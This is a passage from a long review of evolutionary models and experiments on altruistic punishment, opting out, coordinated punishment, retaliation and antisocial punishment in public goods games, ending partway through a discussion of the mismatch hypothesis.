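One answer is that participation is optional. *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, by the political scientist James Fowler (2005), adds nonparticipants to the usual types. Nonparticipants, such as people who hunt alone instead of joining a hunting party, neither contribute to the common benefit nor share in it, and they receive a fixed payoff *s*.

Let *C*, *D* and *P* be the population shares of contributors who don't punish, defectors and punishers. Let *B* be each participant's share of the benefit, which equals *b* times the fraction of participants who contribute, including punishers. The payoffs are:

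Contributor: *B* − *c* − *αpP*

Defector: *B* − *pP*

Punisher: *B* − *c* − *kD* − *αkC*

Here *c* is the cost of contributing, *p* sets the size of the fine, and *k* sets the cost of imposing it. Punishers also fine contributors who don't punish, but that fine is only a fraction *α* of the fine for not contributing.

Suppose *b* = 3, *c* = 1, *p* = 2, *k* = 1, *α* = 0.1 and *s* = 1. If everybody defects, they all earn 0, so people do better by dropping out. Once everybody has dropped out, a lone punisher earns 2 and has nobody to punish, so punishers multiply. Once everybody punishes, a lone defector earns 1 and a lone contributor who doesn't punish earns 1.8, while punishers still earn 2.

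Fowler proves that a population of punishers is the only stable one if *b* − *c* is greater than *s* and *p* is greater than *c*. The first condition means that punishers can take over only if the project leaves people better off than they would be on their own, so punishers could not uphold a harmful custom that people were free to avoid.

Two of the assumptions are hard to accept. A lone contributor earns the full *b* − *c*, even though a joint effort such as a group hunt needs more than one person. Punishers also fine non-punishers when there are no defectors, although nobody could then tell who was unwilling to punish. Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2006), in *Punishing and abstaining for public goods*, built a more realistic version in which the population either settles into a mix of punishers and other contributors or keeps oscillating without any punishers.

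In a small enough population, chance can tip the balance towards punishers. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert et al., 2007) models this. In its main example, the population has 100 members, and five at a time can each join a project or take a safe payoff of 1. Each contribution to the project costs 1, and is tripled and divided equally among the participants. Each punisher pays 0.3 to fine a defector 1. Anyone who joins alone gets the safe payoff.

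If everyone has to take part, a lone punisher grouped with four defectors contributes 1, gets back 0.6 and gives up 1.2 to punish. Its net payoff is −1.6, compared with −0.4 for the four defectors and 0 for defectors in other groups, so the punisher soon disappears.

If people can opt out, they leave when defectors are common, and the groups that still form are small. For each unit contributed, a contributor gets back only 0.6 units in a group of five but 1.5 in a group of two, so contributing in a group of two is profitable even for a selfish person. Punishers do as well as other contributors at this stage, because there are no defectors to punish.

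When everyone has opted out, a single punisher has a 7 percent chance of eventually taking over the population, and so does a single contributor who doesn't punish. But once contributors who don't punish have taken over, a lone defector has an 8 percent chance of replacing them. Punishers are harder to replace. They are vulnerable mainly to contributors who don't punish, and a lone contributor of this kind has only a 1 percent chance of taking over, by luck. As a result, punishers predominate 72 percent of the time. When contributors who don't punish do replace them, defectors follow, people opt out again and punishers get another chance to spread. If participation is compulsory, defectors predominate almost all the time.

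Forcing people to participate can make it harder for punishers to spread. Punishers predominate only 40 percent of the time if they fine nonparticipants as heavily as defectors. A lone punisher among nonparticipants then has to pay to fine them, so its chance of taking over falls from 7 percent to 0.5 percent.

In a comment published with the model, the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew called the model the first cogent answer to how punishment could begin, but argued that it applies only to joint projects that meet three conditions. First, people who opt out must not share in the benefit. Cattle raiders can keep the cows they steal, but warriors who defend a village protect everyone in it. Second, opting out must leave people better off than defecting in a group of defectors. This condition fails if hunters bring their meat back to camp, because a defector can tend a garden all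 day and still scrounge a share. Third, two people must be able to produce as much per person as a large group, which isn't true of whale hunting or building a fort.

Opting out may also work differently when groups compete. In the simulations reported in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, the option to stay out reduced cooperation in small groups. It increased cooperation in large groups only when the payoff for staying out was within a limited range.

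Chance can sometimes help punishers even when nobody can opt out of the game. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, analysed a compulsory game in which payoffs have very little influence on whom people copy. With the costs, fines and returns from Hauert's example, their formulas give punishers a larger long-run share than defectors. But each of the three types still prevails about a third of the time, because such weak selection can't favour any of them by much. Defectors' near-total victory in Hauert's compulsory game therefore depends on how strongly people respond to payoffs.

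### Waiting for enough partners

Punishers could also avoid the burden of acting alone by waiting until there are enough of them. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) argue that people in small societies usually gossip about an offender first, and act only if most of the group thinks punishment is legitimate and likely to work.

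In their model, groups of 18 stay together for 25 periods on average. At the start, each punisher gives up some payoff to signal a willingness to punish. If at least *τ* other members signal too, the punishers contribute and jointly punish everyone who doesn't. Otherwise they defect and punish no one. Nonpunishers defect until the group punishes them, then contribute to avoid further punishment, so they are self-interested conditional cooperators. Even when punishment is likely, members of both types fail to contribute 10 percent of the time.

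A contribution costs *c* and produces a benefit *b*, which the whole group shares equally. If *m* punishers act against one target, each bears a cost of *k*/*m*². Doubling their number therefore cuts each punisher's cost to a quarter and the total cost to a half. The cost of the signal, the value of *k* and the target's loss are each 1.5*c*.

These rules give roughly the following total payoffs when *b* = 2*c* and the group has just enough punishers to act. The unit is the cost of one contribution.

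| Punishers in the group | Cost to each of punishing one person | Total payoff of a punisher | Total payoff of a nonpunisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −71 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.38 | −6 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 11 | 17 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 15 | 17 |

If too few people signal, nobody contributes. Nonpunishers then get 0 and those who signalled lose 1.5, far less than the 71 a punisher would lose by acting alone.

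Punishers always earn less than the other members of their group. But suppose a group needs four punishers for cooperation to start. If it has exactly four, each of them does better by punishing than by not punishing, because cooperation never starts with only three. If it has five, any one of them would gain by not punishing. Being a punisher is an advantage only in groups that have exactly the number required, so punishers can spread only if those groups are common enough to make up for the losses in all the others.

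When group members are unrelated and *b* = 2*c*, punishers can last only if each one requires at least three other punishers in the group before punishing. At this threshold, the payoffs imply that punishers start to increase only after reaching about 9 percent of the population, and then settle at about 23 percent. Coordination greatly reduces the disadvantage of being rare but does not quite eliminate it, because the first punisher still loses some payoff by signaling when nobody else responds.

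A little relatedness within groups can allow rare punishers to spread. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles use 0.07 as a rough estimate for groups of foragers. If each of the other 17 members has a 7 percent chance of sharing a rare punisher's type, about one in nine groups with a rare punisher will contain at least three others. With *b* = 2*c*, punishers gain about 11 in that one group, which is slightly less than their combined loss in the other eight, at 1.5 each. With *b* = 4*c*, the gain is more than 50, and punishers spread from very small numbers.

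Boyd, Gintis and Bowles found that rare punishers could invade in this second case if they required one, two or three partners. The result also held in groups of 72, and at lower relatedness if cooperation was somewhat more valuable. Punishers who require more partners can't then replace those who require fewer, so a minority continues to do the punishing. Four punishers in a group of 18 secure about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds would bring.

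The model depends on punishers losing less in total as more of them join in. If four people punishing together lost as much in total as one person acting alone, punishers would have to be much more common before they could last. Signaling must also involve a large enough loss to deter liars, who would signal to start the punishment and then leave the others to carry it out.

Whether such punishment is altruistic depends on whether group members are related. When they are unrelated, a punisher in the stable mix of punishers and nonpunishers would earn the same on average after ceasing to punish, so Boyd, Gintis and Bowles conclude that punishment there is not altruistic. When groups contain relatives, punishers may persist even though they earn less than they would by not punishing, so their punishment can be altruistic.

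In either case, the punishers' reward comes from later periods with the same group. Fehr and Gächter's Perfect Strangers played no later periods together and couldn't signal or coordinate, so the model can't directly explain why they punished. Unlike most other models, though, it includes punishers who contribute only when they expect enough others to punish. They are much like the free riders in Weber and colleagues' experiments who contributed under threat of punishment and still paid to punish.

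### Punishers who make allowances

The models above divide people into a few fixed types, whereas real conditional cooperators differ in how much cooperation they need to see before they join in. Battu (2021), in *Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators*, simulated 100 agents who each have their own threshold. An agent's chance of donating is

1/(1 + exp[−*β* × (donations in the last round − threshold)]).

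The number *β* measures how consistently the agent follows its threshold. If the threshold is 10 and 12 agents donated last time, an agent with a *β* of 3 is almost certain to donate, while one with a *β* of 1 donates 88 percent of the time.

After three rounds, agents meet in random pairs and may punish each other. The formula is the same, except that it uses the partner's threshold minus the agent's own. Agents who donate readily therefore punish those who hold back, and the punisher loses a third as much as the target. Agents then tend to copy the threshold and *β* of others who have earned more, with frequent errors.

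| Loss to the target | Chance to punish | Average threshold after 20,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Every generation | 8 |
| 0.9 | Every generation | 17 |
| 3 | Half the time | 14 |
| 0.9 | Half the time | 32 |

A low threshold means that agents cooperate readily. In the last case, donations fell almost to zero.

Battu concludes that strict punishment evolves when punishment is both harsh and frequent, and that more generous punishment evolves when it is only harsh or only frequent. Generous agents reliably punish the most selfish but often spare those only slightly less cooperative than themselves. Sparing them can help the group, because they still punish the worst free riders and donate some of the time.

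But what Battu calls generosity is hard to tell apart from inconsistency. An agent with a *β* of 1 spares 27 percent of partners whose threshold is one point higher than its own, but it also punishes 27 percent of those whose threshold is one point lower, who are more cooperative than it is. The same *β* governs how agents donate and whom they copy, so selection could lower it for reasons unrelated to punishment.

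The simulation also does not show that punishers can spread from small numbers. Its initial thresholds cover the whole range, so many agents are willing to punish from the start. It has no second-order free riders either, because one threshold determines both how readily an agent donates and whom it punishes.

Conditional cooperation can also make cooperation more fragile. *Evolution of Conditional Cooperation* (Janssen, 2022) describes a model in which agents act on what they expect from others. In large groups, these agents cooperated much less than agents in an earlier model with fixed types. A defector in this model reduces the public good and also lowers everyone's expectations, so conditional cooperators stop contributing.

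### Adding reputation and passing on help

In the newest of these models, defectors help protect the punishers. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2026) replaces the public goods game with encounters between two people, one of whom can help the other. The helper loses *c* and the recipient gains *b*. Everyone knows whether everyone else's reputation is good or bad.

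Their integrated strong reciprocators help anyone they meet if somebody helped them in the previous round. If nobody did, they help people with a good reputation and punish people with a bad one. Only those who follow these rules keep a good reputation. Defectors have a bad one, and so do people who help everybody, because they help defectors even when the rules require punishment.

Without punishment, reciprocators and defectors reach a stable mix in which the share of reciprocators is

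(*b* − 2*c*)/(*b* − *c*).

If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, half the population are reciprocators. Defectors survive because people who have just received help go on to help whomever they meet next. As defectors become more common, fewer people receive help and pass it on, so defectors lose their advantage.

Now let reciprocators pay 0.5 to take 1.5 from someone with a bad reputation. The difference between a reciprocator's payoff and a defector's becomes

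−4*z*² + 3.5*z* − 0.5,

where *z* is the share of reciprocators. This is positive only when *z* is between about 18 and 70 percent. Above 18 percent, reciprocators increase until they reach 70 percent, where the mix is stable. The average payoff there is 1.13, compared with 0.75 in the mix without punishment, so the extra cooperation is worth more than the punishment costs.

However, punishment makes it harder for reciprocators to get started. They can increase from any starting share if they don't punish, but die out if they punish and start below 18 percent. Reciprocators might spread without punishing and then begin to punish once they were common, but Sasaki and Uchida don't model that transition.

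People who help everyone and never punish cannot spread while defectors are present. Reciprocators treat these unconditional helpers and defectors the same way, because both have bad reputations, but the helpers also lose *c* each time they help. They therefore earn exactly *c* less than defectors. In the stable mix, they earn 0.13 while everyone else earns 1.13.

This protection depends on the presence of defectors. Without them, nobody would have a bad reputation, and unconditional helpers would do as well as reciprocators. The unconditional helpers could then become common by chance and allow defectors to return. Strong reciprocators who use reputation and punishment but don't pass on help lose their protection this way, because they eliminate the defectors once they exceed 12.5 percent of the population in this example.

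Keeping track of reputations also takes effort. If that effort lowers fitness at all, unconditional helpers eventually replace the simpler strong reciprocators, and defectors then replace the helpers. Integrated strong reciprocators can withstand a loss of up to about 0.27 in this example, roughly a quarter of the fitness lost by helping.

The protection depends on a demanding social norm. People must give a bad reputation to someone who has never refused to help, and they must agree on everyone's reputation without making mistakes. If some people regarded unconditional helpers as good, those helpers would receive more help and less punishment than defectors, which could make up for what they lose by helping.

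### What happens to second-order free riders

The proposals deal with second-order free riders in different ways.

| Model | Can a few punishers spread? | What happens to cooperators who don't punish |
|---|---|---|
| Fowler | Yes, once people have opted out | Punishers fine them until they disappear |
| Hauert | Yes, with some luck, once people have opted out | They drift in now and then and let defectors return |
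| Boyd, Gintis and Bowles | Yes, with slight relatedness and a large enough benefit | They persist beside the punishers |
| Battu | Not tested | The model leaves them out |
| Sasaki and Uchida | No, punishers must first reach a minimum share | Defectors earn more and keep them out |

Second-order free riders hardly change the share of punishers in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model, even when they contribute from the first period to avoid punishment. They instead replace the nonpunishers who defect at first. If punishers became rarer, more of them would be in groups where cooperation depended on every punisher, and punishing would become more advantageous again.

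People who interact only with their neighbours may not need any of these arrangements. Helbing and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, found that second-order free riders, who cooperate but don't punish, could disappear in such a population without reputations or the chance to opt out. Battu explains that punishers there can become separated from these free riders, who then lose the protection that punishers would have given them in a mixed group.

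The experiments favour models in which second-order free riders, who cooperate but don't punish, survive. Many of Weber and colleagues' conditional cooperators did not punish low contributors, even when punishing was cheap. Fowler's model predicts that such people eventually vanish. It also assumes that punishers fine them. Fowler acknowledges that people in experiments rarely do this, but points out that even a very small fine would be enough in his model.

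## Retaliation, net cost and evidence from outside the laboratory

Fehr and Gächter's subjects could fine free riders without risking retaliation, because the free riders never learned who had fined them. In most of the evolutionary models, punished defectors don't retaliate either. Outside the laboratory, a free rider may insult or hit anyone who tries to punish them. Retaliation adds to the punisher's losses, and a feud can destroy more than the extra cooperation was worth.

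### Hitting back

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a third stage to Fehr and Gächter's game. His subjects, students in London, first contributed and then assigned punishment points at the same prices as in the 2000 study. They then saw who had punished them and could punish only those people in return. Players' ID numbers changed every period, so subjects could take revenge only within the same period.

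Among subjects who changed groups every period, a quarter of the 136 punishments drew punishment in return, and about two thirds of these responses were at least as heavy as the original. The first punishment point costs 1 token to assign. For a contributor with 24 tokens, a one in four chance of receiving a point in return for each point assigned adds about 0.6 tokens to the expected cost.

Contributions in the three sessions averaged 6.8, 2.5 and 5.8 tokens with punishment and counter-punishment, compared with 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2 when nobody could punish. (The working paper gives 3.8 as the overall average with counter-punishment, but its session figures average 5.0.) In a control session where free riders couldn't punish in return, contributions averaged 10.4 tokens and were still above 9 in the final period. With counter-punishment, they had fallen to about 3 by the final period.

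*Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) concludes that cooperators become less willing to punish free riders when free riders can retaliate. Cooperation then breaks down, and these groups earn less than groups that cannot punish.

That outcome is not inevitable. Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, ran a similar game in which players kept the same identification numbers throughout. Groups that could communicate contributed and earned more than groups that could not, whether or not their members could retaliate against punishers. They also found no sign that counter-punishment had lowered cooperation when they compared their results with earlier experiments. Comparing separate experiments gives weaker evidence than Nikiforakis's own control session, but that session had only 12 subjects.

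### Whether the group ends up richer

In a group of four with Fehr and Gächter's return on contributions, each contributed token raises the group's total earnings by 0.6 tokens. At the three-to-one rate, each token spent on punishment lowers the total by 4. For the group to break even, each token spent on punishment must therefore bring in almost 7 extra tokens of contributions. That is hard to achieve in a short game, but in a longer one a group may punish heavily at first and then rely on the threat of punishment to sustain contributions.

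Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, compared games of 10 and 50 periods and found that punishment raised earnings only in the longer games. But subjects had a single, anonymous chance to punish in each period, so even over 50 periods they could not single out whoever had punished them for retaliation.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012) gave people that opportunity in *In the long-run we are all dead*. They put 120 students in Melbourne into 30 groups of four, which stayed together for 30 periods. Ten groups could not punish, and ten had one anonymous round of punishment per period. In the remaining ten, everyone saw who had punished whom, and new rounds of punishment followed until nobody wanted to continue or nobody could. Players in these groups also kept the same identification number, so a dispute could carry over from one period to the next.

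The averages per person in the second half of the game were as follows.

| Punishment allowed | Tokens contributed | Tokens spent on punishment | Tokens earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | – | 22.7 |
| One anonymous round | 14.8 | 0.3 | 27.7 |
| Unlimited rounds, punishers visible | 12.5 | 0.8 | 24.3 |

Members of the groups with unlimited punishment contributed about 8 tokens more than people who couldn't punish. This gained each of them 4.8 tokens, but they lost 3.2 of those to punishment. In the anonymous groups, spending on punishment had fallen by 70 percent since the first half of the game, as one would expect if the threat was now enough to sustain contributions. In the unlimited groups, it had fallen by only a quarter.

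Two feuding groups accounted for most of the heavy punishment, so the average does not describe the other eight well. In the last five periods, groups with unlimited punishment earned 3.2 tokens more per person than groups without punishment, but with so few groups, the data are consistent with both no gain and a gain as large as in the anonymous groups. Engelmann and Nikiforakis's experiment shows that feuds can wipe out the benefits of cooperation, but it does not establish how often this happens.

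*Winners Don't Punish* (Dreber and colleagues, 2008) raises a different objection to punishment. In the experiment, pairs of people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a third option, paying to harm the other player. This option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the people who earned most rarely used it.

This doesn't count against strong reciprocity as a description of behaviour, since the theory already assumes that punishers give something up. Nor does it show that punishing made people earn less, because players who happened to meet cooperative partners would earn more and also have less reason to punish. Players also have little need for punishment in this game, because in a pair, unlike in a larger group, they can hurt a defector by defecting too, without harming anyone else.

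Each of these experiments varied one or two features of the game. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 at once in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They recruited 7,100 people online to play 360 versions of the game, in groups of 2 to 20 and for up to 30 rounds. The versions came in pairs, identical except that players could punish in only one.

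Alsobay and colleagues measured a group's earnings on a scale where 0 is what it would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everybody contributed everything. They first ran 320 versions of the experiment once each, then 40 new ones 8 to 12 times each.

| | First set, without punishment | First set, with punishment | Second set, without punishment | Second set, with punishment |
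|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens contributed | 73% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Earnings, average | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Earnings where punishment helped most | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Earnings where punishment hurt most | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 percent to a loss of 44 percent. The true range is probably narrower, because when many results are noisy, the most extreme ones are usually partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between settings explain about a third of the variation in the effect. The average loss may be partly because the subjects contributed almost three quarters of their tokens even without the threat of punishment. Fehr and Gächter's Strangers contributed less than a fifth, which left much more room for improvement.

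Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first set and used it to predict the second. When they scrambled the information about communication, the model's errors grew by 60 percent. The next most important feature was whether tokens started in the common fund or in private accounts, and scrambling it increased the errors by 18 percent. Players who can talk may agree on what to expect of each other and whom to punish, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

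Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when players could communicate. Gächter, Renner and Sefton, however, found gains in long games without communication, which suggests that their result may depend on other features of the design. Knowing the price of punishment hardly improved the predictions, even though Egas and Riedl had found that it determined whether cooperation survived. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that context may matter more than price, but also that their model may have picked up accidental patterns in the first set.

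The researchers asked 53 academics to make the same predictions. The academics' average forecast was barely more accurate than assuming the same result in every game, while the model explained about half of the variation. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, cautioned in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that a large gap separates these games from settings such as vaccination or recycling.

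### Punishing people who contribute

Alsobay and colleagues varied the game but kept the population much the same. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had instead run one version of the public goods game in 16 cities, from Boston and Zurich to Muscat and Chengdu. The 1,120 participants played ten periods with punishment and ten without, in groups of four that stayed together. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

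People in every city punished free riders. In some cities they also punished those who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, which is known as antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and common in Athens and Muscat. Average contributions with punishment ranged from 18.0 tokens out of 20 in Boston to 5.7 in Athens, and in several cities the option to punish did not clearly raise contributions. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

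*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) similarly describes the experiments as showing that punishment makes cooperation flourish in cooperative social environments. Fehr and Gächter's results from Zurich therefore can't represent people in general. The cities differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish that weak institutions cause antisocial punishment.

Much antisocial punishment may be revenge. Wolff (2012), in *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, notes that people in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment were much more likely to punish antisocially if they had been punished in the previous period. A free rider who can't see who imposed a fine can still guess that it was a high contributor. Anonymity may therefore protect individual punishers without protecting contributors as a group. Cheung used the term "pre-emptive retaliation"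 for the behaviour of low contributors, who expected others to punish them.

An experiment by Nicklisch and Wolff distinguished revenge from unprovoked attacks and found no evidence of unprovoked ones. When Wolff wrote, however, nobody had run such a test in a place where antisocial punishment is common.

### What retaliation does to the models

If hitting back only added to a free rider's losses, selection should remove the habit. Wolff built a model to find out when it would pay. People in groups of three play a public goods game repeatedly, and after each round of punishment the targets can retaliate. There are four types:

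- Punishers contribute and punish anyone who doesn't. If somebody retaliates, they stop punishing, but keep contributing as long as at least one other member does.
- Conditional cooperators contribute on the same terms and never punish.
- Reluctant cooperators defect until somebody punishes them, then behave like conditional cooperators.
- Retaliators never contribute, and hit back at anyone who punishes them.

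In Wolff's main example, contributing costs 1 and gives each of the other two members 2. Punishing or retaliating costs 0.5 and takes 1.5 from the target. A retaliator grouped with two punishers loses 3 to their punishment in the first round and spends 1 on retaliating against them. After that, the punishers stop punishing the retaliator and keep contributing, because each can see the other contributing. This one-time loss of 4 spares the retaliator the cost of contributing, which is 1 per round.

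Retaliation is therefore profitable if the game lasts more than four rounds on average, meaning the chance of another round is above 75 percent. Long relationships usually favour cooperation, but here they also give a bully more time to benefit from having frightened off the punishers.

When the chance of another round is 80 percent, the population can settle at half conditional cooperators and half defectors, with no punishers left and both types earning the same. Conditional cooperators lose a little when grouped with two defectors. They do very well when grouped with each other, but a defector grouped with two conditional cooperators does even better.

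Conditional cooperators can't reach this mix on their own if they start below about 17 percent of the population. Punishers can help them past that point by making reluctant cooperators contribute, if retaliators are still rare. Once cooperation has spread, retaliators multiply and drive the punishers out, leaving a partly cooperative society.

When the chance of another round is only 60 percent, retaliation brings no net gain, and a population of punishers and conditional cooperators can cooperate fully. But full cooperation lasts only if people never switch types at random. With even a little switching, a few defectors keep appearing, punishers lose payoff by punishing them, and conditional cooperators replace the punishers. Defectors then take over until punishers can restart the cycle, and the population spends more time in defection than in cooperation.

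Random switching has the opposite effect at 80 percent, where it keeps a few punishers in the population. If 1 percent of people switch, about 60 percent contribute in the first round and 53 percent in later rounds, compared with 50 and 38 percent when nobody switches.

Wolff chose types that resemble people's behavior in experiments rather than deriving them from a full range of possible strategies. The results also depend on punishers giving up as soon as someone retaliates. Nikiforakis's subjects did roughly this on average, but Engelmann and Nikiforakis's feuding groups did not give up.

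In Wolff's model, nobody attacks contributors without provocation. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, allowed such attacks in a model like Hauert's, in which people can opt out. Every type could punish every other type, so people who had opted out could punish contributors. Those who punished defectors then lost their advantage.

In *Leaving the loners alone* (2012), García and Traulsen replied that the advantage returns if people who opt out take no part in punishment. Which assumption is better depends on the activity. A man who hunts alone in the next valley is out of reach, but a villager who skips a communal project still lives among the people who took part.

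In a related model that Rand and colleagues published in 2010, the only stable population consists of defectors who punish everybody. Wolff objects that such people would do better living alone, so the model can't describe a species that lives in groups.

### Gossip, ridicule and shared sanctions

In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala examined the cost of punishment using evidence from small societies. He accepted a narrow reading of the punishment experiments, that people are willing to pay to punish in the laboratory. But he argued that the field evidence doesn't support a wide reading, that the experiments also show how people sustain cooperation in ordinary life.

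If participants in an experiment can respond to free riders only by paying to fine them, some will pay. According to Guala, members of small stateless societies have less burdensome methods. They gossip about offenders, make fun of them or avoid them. Before doing anything harsher, they usually talk it over, and then they act together so that nobody bears much of the burden or faces the offender's anger alone.

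If punishment costs individuals almost nothing, there is little self-sacrifice for evolution to explain, and self-interest might be enough to account for it.

Bowles, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*, replied that the experiments reveal ethical motives that people also bring to real life, and were never meant to model how groups cooperate. Similarly, a test of grip strength partly indicates how well a person can climb, even though it does not resemble climbing. They added that behaviour in experiments predicts cooperation in the field, and that disciplining defectors in societies without formal authorities is essential and often costly.

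*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, by Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), covers 49 groups in Ethiopia that manage forests in common. Groups in which more members behaved as conditional cooperators in an experiment had forests in better condition, and conditional cooperators enforced the rules by spending time on patrol. These findings support the claim that behaviour in the experiments reflects behaviour outside the laboratory. However, the members of these groups have lasting ties and a continuing stake in the forests, so patrolling may be in their own interest.

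Mathew and Boyd, who co-wrote the reply, had already studied cooperation on a larger scale. For *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (2011), they collected accounts of 88 recent raids by the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa with no central political authority. A raiding party has several hundred warriors, most of whom are not related and do not deal with each other day to day. Each warrior runs a substantial risk of death, and others benefit from the raid, so hanging back is tempting. Some men desert or act as cowards, and the community punishes them with beatings and fines.

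The Turkana evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that people can punish free riders only if they have a state or know each other well. It does less to answer Guala's argument about the cost of punishing. The Turkana punish as a community, as he said small societies do, and records of who was beaten don't show how much each participant lost by punishing or whether they would have acted alone.

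By this point the two sides agreed on much. The title of the reply states that punishment is often coordinated, and two of its authors had already modelled punishers who wait for enough partners. The remaining dispute is over how much each punisher loses.

### Strangers in public places

Ethnographers can observe which sanctions people use but can seldom tell why they use them, because members of a small society expect to meet again and may therefore punish out of self-interest. Field experiments among strangers come closer to the one-shot encounters in which strong reciprocity is supposed to appear.

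Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Norm Enforcement in the City*, had actors break rules of public conduct in the main underground station in Athens. Some dropped litter, and others blocked the side of an escalator that people leave free for walking. The station was so busy that a passenger could hardly expect to meet the offender again. Some passengers objected, but most did nothing. The rule against littering was better known than the escalator rule, yet people were much less likely to react when somebody broke it.

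Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite the Athens study as evidence that fear of counter-punishment deters people from enforcing norms in one-shot encounters. Passengers who objected to someone blocking an escalator could gain by getting past, much like the drivers in the petrol queues of 1979. People gain nothing by confronting a litterer, which may be why fewer did so, although the two violations also differed in other ways. Athens had the lowest contributions of Herrmann and colleagues' 16 cities, so people elsewhere may intervene more often.

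In a later field experiment, *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (2014), Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach also let bystanders withhold help from someone who had broken a norm. Some bystanders confronted the offender and some refused to help, but confrontation was less common when refusing help was an option. Refusing help saves effort and carries little risk of a fight, so a selfish person would do it too. Selfishness is a harder explanation to apply to the minority who confronted the offender, because they took a risk for the benefit of strangers.

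## Whether individual advantage alone can explain strong reciprocity

Critics of strong reciprocity argue that natural selection shaped our emotions for lasting relationships, and that we feel the same emotions when we deal with a stranger only once. Most of the people we deal with in daily life are people we will meet again, and our ancestors probably met even fewer strangers. On this view, the same emotions lead someone to confront a litterer in a crowded Athens station, even though the two will probably never meet again. If the critics are right, one-shot generosity and punishment are by-products of habits that benefited the individuals who had them, and we don't need to explain strong reciprocity as a separate trait.

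Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, calls this idea the mismatch hypothesis, and lists Burnham and Johnson's "evolutionary legacy hypothesis" (2005) and Hagen and Hammerstein's "misapprehension hypothesis" (2006) as other versions. West, El Mouden and Gardner (2011) made the related point that what motivates an act and why the motive evolved are separate questions. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, illustrate this with contraception. Men are attracted to women who are on birth control, but nobody concludes that attraction evolved for something other than reproduction. They argue that the instinct to punish in an anonymous one-shot game may likewise have evolved to get the punisher better treatment.

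### Fehr and Henrich's reply

Fehr and Henrich reasoned that if people were misapplying old habits, they would behave much the same whether or not they expected to meet again, but experiments show that they behave differently. In one experiment, responders played ten ultimatum games, each with a different proposer. When proposers could see how a responder had behaved before, 82 percent of responders immediately raised the lowest offer they would accept. Of 172 students, about 80 percent also said they would be much angrier with a long-term partner who cheated them than with a stranger who did the same.

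These results rule out the crude claim that people can't tell partners from strangers, but they don't show that people adjust perfectly to the difference. Suppose someone instinctively puts the chance of meeting again at 90 percent for a partner and 10 percent for a stranger. That person will treat the two differently, but will still cooperate with the stranger if a 10 percent chance makes cooperation worthwhile. Treating partners and strangers differently therefore doesn't settle why people give anything to strangers at all, which the critics have to explain.

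Fehr and Henrich also asked 120 subjects whether they had believed the instructions about anonymity and new partners, and 96 percent said yes. Critics replied that the mistake might be unconscious, but Fehr and Henrich objected that nobody had specified such a mechanism well enough to test it.

Their second argument is that one-off encounters mattered in the past. Among the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari, an average adult with grown children had about 24 long-term exchange partners, and visiting them meant crossing an area where more than a thousand people lived. In the drought of 1952, seven groups gathered at a water hole that many of them had not used in living memory. Encounters could also be deadly. Foragers at the southern tip of South America killed several of Magellan's sailors who approached their camp without performing the ritual for strangers. Selection should therefore have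 favoured people who could recognise a stranger and withhold cooperation. This is good evidence that bands were not isolated, but it explains caution towards strangers better than generosity.

Third, other primates live in small groups with plenty of repeated contact, but don't mistakenly cooperate with strangers, even in large groups in zoos. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because unrelated primates cooperate much less than humans do and so have less of a habit to misapply. A harder question for the critics is why repeated contact would have produced so much more reciprocity in humans.

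### When a wasted favour is the cheaper mistake

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, gave the critics' idea the precise form that Fehr and Henrich had found missing. In their model, agents meet in pairs without knowing for certain whether they will meet again. An agent can err by cooperating in a one-shot encounter or by defecting in what would have become a long relationship.

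Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit to give its partner 3, and repeated encounters last ten rounds on average. Cooperators play Tit-for-Tat, and the others always defect. The payoffs with a cooperative partner are as follows.

| Encounter | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting | Loss from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Repeated | 20 | 3 | 17 |

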